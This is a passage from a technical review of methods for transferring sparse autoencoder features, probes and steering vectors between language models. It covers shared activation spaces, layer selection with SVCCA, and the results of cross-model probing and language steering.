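Kim and colleagues attach a new model by training only its encoder and decoder adapters, with everything else frozen. The encoder adapter learns to match the average of the source models' shared vectors for the same text, and the decoder adapter learns to restore the new model's activation. With 3,000 matched text positions for training, searching another model's 3,600 shared vectors with one from OLMo, or the reverse, retrieved the same text 88–90% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99.6% with 10,000 positions and barely changed with 100,000. However, the whitening statistics come from about 200,000 activations of the new model,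 which may not be counted in the 10,000.

The width of the shared space limits how much of a large model's activation it can preserve. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the shared space has 3,072. If whitening gives every direction equal variance, the shared space can preserve about 75% of the variance, and Kim and colleagues measured 73%. The same calculation predicts 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Qwen3-14B, close to the measured 83% and 59%. But sending OLMo's activations into the shared space and back raised its loss by only 0.043 nats, probably because many of the lost directions vary little in the original activations.

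### One SAE in the shared space

Kim and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, on 400,000 shared vectors from the four source models. For the same text, the active features in two source models had an average Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either model) of 0.59 to 0.61, which means the two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. OLMo's overlap with each source model was 0.60 to 0.61, although the SAE's training data included none of OLMo's activations.

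That is a good result for an attached model, but, as with SharedSAE, training directly rewards some of this agreement. There is less evidence that the features mean the same thing in each model. Kim and colleagues show a feature for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities that respond to the same kind of text in several models, including OLMo, but they picked both from the features with the highest agreement. Across 590 candidate features, the median overlap between the texts that most strongly activated a feature in different models was 0.57.

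The SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.132 to 0.145 on the source models and 0.106 on OLMo. These figures measure how well the SAE reconstructs the shared vector, so they exclude anything lost in the adapters. OLMo has the lowest FVU even though it loses the most on the way into the shared space.

The shared networks are nonlinear, so one can't fold this SAE into a target model's coordinates the way Chen and colleagues do with affine stitches. A feature also has no fixed decoder direction in any one model, because its contribution to the activation depends on which other features are active.

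### What 93.8–98.8% utility means

According to Kim and colleagues, the shared SAE retains 93.8% to 98.8% of the utility of native SAEs, which they trained separately on each model with the same dictionary size, sparsity and amount of data. They define utility retained as

(loss increase from zeroing − loss increase from the shared SAE) / (loss increase from zeroing − loss increase from the native SAE).

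The table gives the loss increases in nats, with the ratio between the two SAEs added.

| Model | Native SAE | Shared SAE | Shared ÷ native | Activation set to zero | Utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.090 | 0.268 | 3.0 | 4.823 | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.061 | 0.349 | 5.7 | 6.794 | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.078 | 0.284 | 3.6 | 6.579 | 96.8% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.082 | 0.189 | 2.3 | 8.682 | 98.8% |
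| OLMo-2-7B | 0.128 | 0.398 | 3.1 | 4.485 | 93.8% |

Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that it inflates these percentages, as it does other recovery scores. On Falcon3, an SAE that raised the loss by one nat would still retain 89% of the native SAE's utility, even though the model would give the correct token only about 37% of its usual probability. It is more informative to compare the loss increases directly, and the shared SAE increases the loss 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as a native one. OLMo gives the correct token about 88% of its usual probability with the native SAE and about 67% with the shared one.

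The adapters cause little of the extra damage. For the four source models, mapping activations into the shared space and back, without an SAE, barely changed the loss. OLMo's loss rose by 0.043 nats, only about a sixth of the gap between its two SAEs. The rest must come from the SAE's errors in the shared space, where a small squared error can still affect something a particular model depends on. The shared SAE also had to cover four models with a dictionary no larger than each native SAE's. It could be useful for comparing features across models, but a native SAE is better for replacing one model's activations.

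### Which models pass the screen

All these results come from models that had passed the retrieval screen against Llama-3.2-3B. For each candidate, Kim and colleagues fitted ridge maps in both directions on 40,000 text positions.

| Candidate | Correct text retrieved | Variance explained, Llama → candidate | Variance explained, candidate → Llama | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.408 | 0.356 | Retained |
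| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 | Retained |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.345 | 0.444 | Retained |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.400 | 0.380 | Retained |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.060 | −0.102 | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.044 | −0.052 | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.180 | −0.030 | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.100 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.300 | −1.334 | Rejected |

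The screen rejected five of the nine candidates, and using Qwen as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. Kim and colleagues later attached ten more checkpoints successfully, but all ten belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. OLMo is therefore the only attached model from a family that the system wasn't built on.

Even the retained models had only 35–44% of their variance explained. Retrieval can still be nearly perfect because the prediction only has to be closer to the right activation than to 4,095 wrong ones. A linear prediction that explains 40% of the variance has a correlation of about √0.4, or 0.63, with the right activation. If activations varied equally in 100 independent directions, its correlations with the wrong activations would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of the 4,095 would typically be around 0.35. Retrieval would easily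 find the right text even though the map missed 60% of the variance, so high retrieval accuracy is weak evidence that an SAE would work on the mapped activations.

### Why other methods align Gemma and Mistral models

Gemma and Mistral models can share features with the others. Puri and colleagues aligned Ministral-8B, a later model from the company behind Mistral-7B, with an atlas built on Gemma 2 2B. Ministral-8B reached an average precision of 0.49, as high as any model's. Gemma-3-1B also works well in SharedSAE.

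In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) get the opposite ranking of Mistral and Qwen. They train a dictionary on four models and attach a fifth by fitting only a linear decoder, so the feature strengths still come from the original four. Mistral-7B attached with an FVU of 0.59 and a loss increase of 0.27 nats, compared with 0.73 and 1.04 nats for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B was one of the four original models in both cases.

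Part of the explanation is that these are different models. Gemma-3-1B may be easier to align than Gemma-3-4B, and Ministral-8B easier than Mistral-7B. The tests also differ. In the screen, a map must identify one exact text among thousands, while a concept query only has to find text on the right topic. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) used a coarser test of this kind. It described directions for behaviors such as refusal by their similarity to each model's activations on 300 fixed prompts. Directions for the same behavior had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, so Mistral-7B aligned well here despite failing the later screen. Gemma-2 reached only 0.19 with the other four, which suggests that at least some Gemma models are harder to align.

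The preprocessing could also matter. The screen standardizes each coordinate but doesn't whiten, and it uses a fixed ridge penalty of 100. If a few enormous activations inflate a coordinate's standard deviation, its ordinary variation becomes tiny after standardizing. If that variation has a variance of 0.001, its squares add up to 40 over 40,000 positions. In a regression on that coordinate alone, the penalty would then shrink the weight to 40/(40 + 100), or 29% of the size it would have without the penalty. Ognev and colleagues tuned the penalty and found no such outliers at the layers they used. Their ridge map from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3 worked moderately well, despite large differences in activation size between their models.

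Another possibility is that the text positions were mismatched. Kim and colleagues checked that token boundaries lined up for the models they kept and for Qwen2.5-7B, but they report no such check for the rejected models. They also don't report trying to attach a rejected model with the full system, whose whitening might have helped.

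## Choosing which layers and sites to connect

Even when two models align well, connecting them requires choosing a site (such as the residual stream or an MLP output), a layer in the source model, and a layer in the target model. Most researchers use the residual stream, and they often pick the source layer for convenience. The target layer is the hardest choice, and the only direct comparison of several target layers covers three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

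### Why the residual stream is the usual site

Models of different depth spread the same computation over different numbers of blocks. Suppose a 12-layer model's sixth MLP block adds (4, 0) to the residual stream when the text is about chess. A 24-layer model might add (1, 0) in its eleventh block and (3, 0) in its twelfth. (This ignores the difference in coordinates, which a stitch would handle.) No single MLP output in the larger model matches the smaller model's, but the residual stream after the twelfth block contains the full (4, 0). Because the residual stream is a running total, comparing it between models depends much less on which block added each part.

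A hybrid that starts in one model and finishes in another also has to join them at the residual stream, because replacing one MLP output would leave the rest of the receiving model's stream in place.

MLP sites can still work for finding concepts. Puri and colleagues translated features from an atlas on Gemma's residual stream into MLP neurons in other models. Even for GPT-2, average precision was 0.36, compared with 0.046 by chance. The two sites don't have to match because the method only compares how strongly whole sentences activate the features and the neurons, and doesn't reconstruct activations. Puri and colleagues didn't run the same test on the residual stream, so their result doesn't show which site is better.

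Rebuilding activations looks harder at MLP sites than on the residual stream. In the pruning experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE explained almost as much variance as a newly trained one did on the residual stream, but clearly less on MLP outputs. There is even less evidence for attention heads, which Puri and colleagues describe as a promising extension and leave to future work.

### Picking the source layer

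Chen and colleagues say they chose the source layer arbitrarily. That is fine for testing whether stitching works, but someone who wants to use particular features needs a layer that has them.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, recommend trying several layers and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. They note that middle-to-late layers are the usual choice. But when they used SAEs to detect unusual inputs, such as text full of typos, they got consistent classifications whichever layer they chose.

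Another option is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another run to find the layers where this changes the answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* used patching on multiple-choice questions to choose layer 9 of the 18-layer chat version of Gemma 2B for its first SAE.

Both methods find the layer where a feature is most useful in the source model. Neither has been tested for finding the layer whose features transfer best, which could be a different layer. A source layer may have an excellent feature for a concept that the target model represents in a less accessible way.

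### How SVCCA works

Once they had a source layer, Chen and colleagues chose the target layer with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), the measure that Lan and colleagues used to compare matched features. Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Here it measures how closely a linear map could relate two layers' activations on the same tokens, in four steps:

1. Put each layer's activations in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and subtract each column's average.
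2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which each table varies most. Keep enough of them to cover most of the variance, commonly 99%, and discard the rest as noise.
3. Find one weighted combination of the kept directions in each layer such that the two combinations have the highest possible correlation across tokens. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continue until one layer runs out of directions.
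4. Average these correlations.

The third step can be computed directly, without a search. Let U have one column for each direction kept in the first layer. Each column lists that direction's value on every token and is scaled to length 1. Let V be the same for the second layer. The correlations are the singular values of UᵀV.

Here is an invented example with four tokens and two coordinates per layer.

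| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, coordinate 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Source, coordinate 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Target, coordinate 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Target, coordinate 2 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The first coordinates have a correlation of 1 and the second coordinates have a correlation of 0.6. Every other pairing has a correlation of 0, so no other combination gives higher correlations, and the SVCCA score is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8.

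Chen and colleagues chose the target layer with the highest SVCCA score. They preferred SVCCA because it needs only a small sample of activations, relates directly to how well a linear map can work, and tolerates noise in directions with little variance.

### Where SVCCA can mislead

SVCCA counts every direction it keeps equally, but a stitch's squared error depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. In the example, the best affine map from source to target explains all the variance in the target's first coordinate and 36% (0.6²) in its second. The two coordinates have equal variance, so the map explains 68% of the total. If the first coordinate were three times as large, the map would explain 94%, and if the second were three times as large, it would explain 42%. The SVCCA score is 0.8 in all three cases, so the layer with the highest score may not be the one that a stitch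 can predict best.

A small sample also inflates the score. For two unrelated sets of activations, the average squared correlation is roughly the larger number of kept directions divided by the number of tokens. With 600 directions and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.06, so a typical correlation would be about 0.24 by chance. The inflation is greater for target layers that keep more directions, which could change which layer scores highest. A simple control is to shuffle the tokens in one of the two sets and recompute the score to see how much of it remains.

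Very large activations cause a separate problem for SVCCA. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction held 99.7% of the variance at a middle layer, even with the first token excluded. A 99% variance cutoff would keep only that direction, so the score would leave out nearly everything an SAE is meant to describe. Removing activations with extremely large norms before computing SVCCA should prevent this in most models.

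### Relative depth of the chosen layers

The obvious alternative to SVCCA is to connect layers at equal relative depth, meaning the same fraction of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues read activations before the named layer runs, so "layer 3" of a six-layer model means that three of the six layers have run. The table compares the layers they chose with those at equal relative depth.

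| Pair | Source layers run | Source depth | Target layers run | Target depth | Equal-depth target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 4 of 12 | 0.33 | 6 |
| GPT-2 Small → Medium | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 10 of 24 | 0.42 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 20 of 26 | 0.77 | 33 of 42 | 0.79 | 32 |

SVCCA picked a layer two earlier than the equal-depth rule would have for Pythia and GPT-2, and one later for Gemma. Equal depth would have been a good first guess for these pairs, though not exact. The largest mismatch in relative depth, 0.33 versus 0.50 in Pythia, is only one source layer, because each layer of Pythia-70M is 17% of the model's depth.

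These pairs can't show which rule leads to better transfer, because Chen and colleagues didn't report stitches or SAEs at the equal-depth layers and left the effect of layer choice to future work. SVCCA's layers may be better, or layers 4 and 6 of Pythia-160M might have worked about equally well.

### The depth sweep on the Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues used the equal-depth rule for the Universal Activation Bus, reading every source model at half depth, for example at layer 14 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They also tried other relative depths from 0.25 to 0.75. Across this range, the variance explained after sending OLMo-2-7B's activations into the shared space and back fell smoothly from 0.771 to 0.762, so they conclude that half depth is not a narrow optimum.

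That conclusion is reasonable for the round trip, but the sweep gives little evidence about the depths at which models are most alike. The width of the shared space limits OLMo's explained variance to roughly 75% at any depth, so the result would be nearly flat even if the models agreed much better at some depths than at others. The sweep also used only one onboarded model and didn't compare mismatched depths. Measuring how well a shared SAE works at each depth would be more informative.

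In the same project, Kim and colleagues connected one model at a different depth from the others. They wanted to reuse a tool that describes activations in words, which was available for layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a depth of 0.71. They therefore attached that layer to the shared space built from half-depth activations. Retrieval of matching text was 100%, and mapping activations into the shared space and back lost only slightly more variance than the space's width makes unavoidable. Retrieval is a lenient test, but the result at least shows that a usable connection doesn't require equal depth.

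### Reading and steering at five layers of Llama

Puri and colleagues kept their atlas at layer 20 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and aligned it with five layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. To test reading, they ran the single-feature translation test on 100 atlas features at each Llama layer. To test steering, they added translated directions for ten concepts to the model's activations while it continued 32 prompts.

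The steering score is the increase in the share of outputs that express the concept, divided by the largest possible increase. If 10% of outputs mention London without steering and 55% do with it, the score is (55 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 50%. The table gives the results for orthogonal Procrustes, with random directions as a baseline for steering.

| Llama layer | Approximate depth | Reading: average precision, MLP neurons | Steering score, residual stream | Steering score, random direction |
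|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 27% | 2% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 37% | 5% |
| 19 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 43% | 3% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 47% | 3% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 55% | 7% |

Reading worked best at layer 19, while steering grew stronger through layer 30. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave the same ranking of layers for reading. But all three versions share the same pretraining, so this is much weaker evidence than three unrelated models would provide.

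The atlas is about 0.8 of the way through Gemma, so the equal-depth rule would have chosen layer 25 of Llama. Layer 19 did somewhat better than layer 25 at reading. But this comparison is between Gemma's residual stream and Llama's MLP neurons, and the best depth may differ between sites.

The comparison between reading and steering has the same problem, because the reading test used MLP neurons and the steering test used the residual stream. The best layer could differ because of the task, the site, or both. Running both tests at both sites would separate the two effects.

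The rise in steering may also partly reflect how Puri and colleagues measured it. They took the highest score over a range of steering strengths, and the rating covered only whether the concept was present, so incoherent text could score well. A direction added near the end of the model passes through few remaining layers and can push particular words directly into the output. Chen and colleagues also steered at layers about three-quarters of the way through, but they didn't compare this depth with others. Steering all five Llama layers at once scored 85%, so someone who only needs a strong effect may not have to pick a single layer.

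### How long features persist within one model

If a feature persists over several layers, choosing a target layer slightly too early or too late should do little harm. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) tests whether features persist by matching them between Gemma Scope SAEs on different layers of Gemma 2 2B. It searches for the one-to-one matching with the smallest squared difference between the SAEs' weights. The weights can be compared directly, without running any text, because all layers of one model write to the same residual stream.

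Residual stream vectors grow longer with depth, and the SAEs' activation thresholds grow with them, while the decoder directions all have length 1. To account for this difference in scale, Balagansky and colleagues first folded each feature's threshold into its weights, which improved the matches. Suppose a feature has threshold 2, decoder direction (1, 0) and strength 6 on some token. Folding halves its encoder weights and doubles its decoder direction, which gives threshold 1, direction (2, 0) and strength 3. The feature still contributes (6, 0) to the reconstruction, but its decoder direction now reflects the typical scale at that layer.

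A language model then compared the matched features' descriptions. For matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers, roughly a fifth of the model's depth. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the early failures to SAEs with very different L0. The SAEs on layers 0 to 4 had L0 values from 59 to 141, and choosing SAEs with more similar L0 made the matched features explain noticeably more variance. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because L0 stayed between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10. The researchers also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions harder to compare. Whatever the cause, choosing a target layer slightly away from the right one looks riskier in the first third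 of the model.

Another test encoded activations at one layer, replaced each feature with its match at the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's SAE, skipping the computation in between. From layer 10 onward this did little damage, but skipping the layer and using the original SAE's own reconstruction, without any matching, worked at least as well. The result is therefore better evidence that one layer changes the residual stream little than that the matches are good.

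### Reusing an SAE at another layer

An SAE trained on one layer can also be a starting point for training an SAE on another layer of the same model. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SAEs from nearby layers instead of training each one from scratch in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*. The transfer worked both forward to later layers and backward to earlier ones.

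Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group-SAE*, went further and trained one SAE for each group of neighboring layers with similar residual streams. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept differences within each group below a fixed cutoff. The table gives the compute for covering a whole model, including generating activations, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| Model | Layers | Groups | One SAE per layer | One SAE per group | Saving |
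|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

The groups average only two or three layers, but Balagansky and colleagues could follow features across five. These findings are compatible because a whole dictionary has to fit every layer in its group, while an individual feature can persist after many others have changed.

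Someone who wants SAEs throughout a target model could combine the two kinds of reuse by transferring one SAE from the source model, training it further, and then fine-tuning copies of it for neighboring layers. That might take less compute than fitting a stitch for every layer, but nobody in this literature appears to have tried it.

### Why neighboring target layers may do equally well

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps between layers of the same model and found that an earlier layer explains a large fraction of the variance in a later one. In Gemma 2 9B, the fit worsened as the gap grew from four to eight layers.

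This has a direct consequence for stitching. Write activations as rows, as for the stitches earlier, and suppose a stitch predicts the target's activation y at one layer from the source's activation x:

y ≈ xP + b.

If the target's activation y′ a few layers later is nearly an affine function of y,

y′ ≈ yA + c,

then substituting gives

y′ ≈ x(PA) + (bA + c).

This is another affine stitch, from the source to the later layer. When nearby layers predict each other well, a stitch that works for one should also work fairly well for the other, and their SVCCA scores should be similar. A one-layer gap between SVCCA's choice and the equal-depth rule's, as in Gemma, may therefore hardly matter.

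The argument covers only the part of y′ that can be predicted linearly from y. The most interesting features of a layer may be the ones it has just computed, and a stitch can miss those even when it explains most of the variance at a later layer.

### Connecting several layers at once

ReSAE, short for residualized sparse autoencoder, targets exactly that newly computed part. For each pair of chosen layers, Poduval and colleagues subtract the affine prediction and train the later SAE on what remains:

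r = y′ − (yA + c).

To rebuild y′, they apply the same affine map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

The experimenters compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. ReSAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (78.0–86.4%, depending on sparsity, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs). But when the experimenters replaced the activations at all four layers with SAE reconstructions, and every SAE received clean activations as input, ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. With 320 active features per layer, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In the more realistic setting, where later SAEs receive activations already altered by earlier replacements, ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320 active features per layer, and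 ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest active features.

Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from replacing several layers together with the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone. In an invented example, if replacing each of four layers alone raises the loss by 0.3 nats and replacing all four raises it by 0.7, the difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Ordinary SAEs had large negative differences, especially with few active features. One plausible reason is that SAEs at different layers lose some of the same information, which can only be lost once. For ReSAEs with 80 or more active features, the difference was much closer to zero. When transferring ordinary SAEs to several layers, measuring their combined effect directly is therefore more reliable than adding up the single-layer results.

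*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* takes the opposite approach and trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's features. In the first phase, 64 features are active per layer, and they are trained to predict the next layer's activations. In the second phase, 32 are active, and the target becomes the next layer's features, starting at the output and working backward. Across eight models, features in neighboring layers corresponded more closely with this method than with seven others, but the training directly rewards that correspondence. The paper therefore relies mainly on steering and ablation experiments as independent evidence.

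It also gives a simple way to check how features connect between layers. Multiplying the later layer's encoder by the earlier layer's decoder gives a matrix of how strongly each earlier feature affects each later feature's score. A column of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) means the earlier feature mostly affects one later feature, while (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) means its influence is spread across all three. The calculation leaves out biases and the sparsity rule, so it shows potential connections rather than actual effects.

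Neither method has been tested across models, and both would complicate a transfer. A ReSAE's features describe what is new since the previous chosen layer, so the target model would need a matching pair of layers and its own affine map between them. Sparse-to-sparse features depend on a chain that runs to the source model's output, which would break if the target model had a different number of layers.

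### A procedure for choosing

Some evidence supports most steps of the following procedure for two models of different sizes, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Use the residual stream.** This is the best-supported choice for transferring a whole SAE. MLP neurons are a reasonable option for searching a model by concept, but attention sites remain untested in the cross-model work covered here.

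2. **Choose the source layer by what the features are for.** Start with the layers that have a good public SAE, and test on held-out data which one does the job best in the source model. Middle-to-late layers are a sensible place to begin, with later ones worth trying for steering. Whether the best source layer before transfer is still the best one afterward is untested.

3. **Score every target layer with SVCCA.** Use many more tokens than there are dimensions, leave out special tokens and extremely large activations, and subtract the score from a shuffled control. One pass through each model provides the activations for every layer. The shuffled control and the filtering follow from the mathematics, but no one has measured whether they improve the choice for SAE transfer.

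4. **Keep about three candidates.** Include the layer with the highest score, the layer at equal relative depth, and one between or next to them. If the scores are nearly tied, the equal-depth layer is as good a guess as any. A surprising winner far from equal depth deserves a check for an off-by-one error or a dominant direction.

5. **Fit a stitch for each candidate and test the transferred SAE.** At the published estimates for Pythia, fitting stitches for three layers takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 3.5% of a full SAE training run, not counting the compute for generating activations. For reusing labels, compare how well each feature's activations correlate between the source and the target. For saving compute, give each SAE the same short training run and compare it with one started from random weights at the same layer. The raw loss increase is a poor way to choose between layers, because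 errors at different depths affect the output differently. This is the most important untested step, since it would show whether SVCCA picks better layers than equal depth does.

6. **Test several layers together if they will be used together.** The experiments on Pythia-1.4B support this step for SAEs trained on a single model. Transferred SAEs have larger errors to begin with, and how those errors combine across layers is unknown.

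## Testing transferred features by probing, steering and running the model

Reconstruction can be good even when individual features have changed, so transferred features need separate tests. Researchers use probing to test whether a feature still detects its concept, and steering to test whether adding its decoder direction to an activation still changes the model's behavior. They can also check whether a feature still affects the same kinds of later computation, or replace an activation with one from another model and see whether the target model can continue from it. Transferred features do best on probing, which is the least demanding of these tests.

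### Probing with transferred SAE features

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues tested sparse probes, which use only k features of an SAE. They took each feature's average activation on positive examples, subtracted its average on negative ones, and kept the k features with the largest differences. After training a classifier on those features in Pythia-70M, they used their stitches to move the SAE to Pythia-160M and probed the larger model with the same k features. They did this for six values of k, from 1 to 50, on eight datasets.

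In one version, they reused the small model's classifier unchanged, without any labeled examples from the larger model. This worked clearly better than random features on most datasets, but did poorly on the ones about code and language. In the other version, they kept the transferred features but retrained the classifier on labeled examples from the larger model. The retrained classifier almost matched a probe built on the larger model's own SAE, even on code and language. Their results on GPT-2 were similar.

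The transferred features therefore still carried the information about code and language, but their strengths had probably shifted. Suppose a "Python" feature fires at 5 on Python and 1 on other code, and the classifier's threshold is 3. If transfer halves these strengths to 2.5 and 0.5, the old classifier never labels anything "Python", while one with a threshold of 1.5 makes no mistakes. So when reusing a probe, it helps to check its threshold on a few labeled examples from the target model.

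Probes trained on the full activation also transferred. A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M's mapped activations as one trained directly on Pythia-160M, so someone who only wants a classifier doesn't need an SAE.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

Transferring to a larger model uses the down matrix for probes, as for encoder directions, and the up matrix for steering vectors, as for decoder directions. The transferred probe and steering vector can point in quite different directions.

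Suppose a concept has strength s, and the source model stores it in one coordinate, x = s. The target model stores it in two coordinates, y = (s + n, n), where n is unrelated to the concept and averages zero. Subtracting the target's second coordinate from its first gives s, so the probe direction is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1, but a probe along (1, 0) would read s + n, which could be mostly noise.

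Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used Wikipedia sentences to fit affine maps between each ordered pair of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment with each of the six maps, which gave twelve tests. They scored probes by the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

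With the correct map, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with the map meant for steering vectors, the figure was between −10% and 17%. Using the wrong map can therefore make a good probe look as if it doesn't transfer.

The 81–91% somewhat overstates how well the probes transferred. The target's own probes scored close to perfect, and near that ceiling, large differences in how well a probe separates the classes barely change the score. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. That is still a good result for three separately trained families, especially since the maps were trained without any text about the two concepts.

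### Probes in a shared space

Kim and colleagues trained probes in the shared space of their Universal Activation Bus, using examples from its four source models, then applied them unchanged to OLMo-2-7B. Across nine topics and behaviors, the probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the source models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Some of these tests were easier than they sound. In the toxicity test, the toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news stories, so a probe could succeed by recognizing news. The refusal, sentiment, emotion and bias tests were fairer because each took both classes of examples from the same dataset. OLMo scored 0.970 on refusal, 0.968 on sentiment, 0.863 on emotion and 0.853 on bias. The first three scores are within or above the source models' ranges, but the bias score is well below their range of 0.956–0.988.

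The same project shows that information can survive a transfer but be missing from the output of the tool that uses it. Kim and colleagues mapped activations into Qwen2.5-7B's space, used an existing tool to describe them in words, and trained a text classifier to use each description to identify which of the nine categories the input belonged to. The classifier was right for 95.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations and 84.9% of OLMo's. Most of the drop came from sentiment texts, of which it recognized only 6%, even though the shared sentiment probe had worked very well on OLMo.

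### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "cross-model transfer" to mean predicting one model's behavior from another model's features. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B answer factual questions and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. They also ran the questions through Gemma 2 2B and its own Gemma Scope SAE, then trained a new classifier on the 2B model's features to predict whether the 9B model had answered correctly. They did not move any feature, activation or probe between the models.

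When the questions included the correct context, the classifiers scored above 0.8 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally. Changing or removing the context reduced the score by about 20%. The 2B model's features predicted the 9B model's correctness about as well as the 9B model's own features did, and sometimes better.

This could be useful for monitoring a large model with less compute, but it is weak evidence that the two models share features. Some questions are harder than others for almost any model, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing hard questions. The features that mattered most also had little in common across models. For questions with the original context, the 2B model's top features included ones for programming syntax and customer engagement, the 9B base model's included cooking terms and women's health, and the 9B chat model's included email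 addresses and legal violations.

In the same paper, Gallifant and colleagues also moved SAEs between models. They took SAEs trained on the text model Gemma 2B (first generation) and applied them unchanged to a version extended to process images. At layer 12, a feature labeled as being about ocean animals fired on 77 of 100 dolphin pictures. A feature labeled "cloud computing" fired on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. So features can respond sensibly to a new kind of input while their old labels become misleading.

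### How language steering works

Chen and colleagues tested whether a steering vector from one model could make another answer in a particular language. They averaged the activations on text in that language, subtracted the average on the English translations, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get v. For each activation x, they then computed

c = z̄ − ⟨x, v⟩

x′ = x + cv,

where ⟨x, v⟩ is the amount of v already in x and z̄ is the average amount on text in the chosen language. This sets the component along v to a typical value for that language and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

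For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), x = (1, 2) and z̄ = 5. The component of x along v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so c = 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. The steered activation is (1, 2) + 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.68, 4.24), whose component along v is 5.

To transfer v, Chen and colleagues multiplied it by the stitch's matrix, scaled it back to length 1, and measured z̄ again in the target model. So the direction came from the source model, but its strength came from running text in the chosen language through the target model.

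### Steering Gemma 2 into other languages

Chen and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward each of 20 languages on 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language, then automatically detected the language of each response. The table shows, for some of these languages, the percentage of responses in the chosen language when using each model's own vector or one transferred from the other model. Without steering, that percentage was at most 1%.

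| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Polish | 1% | 1% | 62% | 18% |
| Romanian | 0% | 1% | 40% | 9% |

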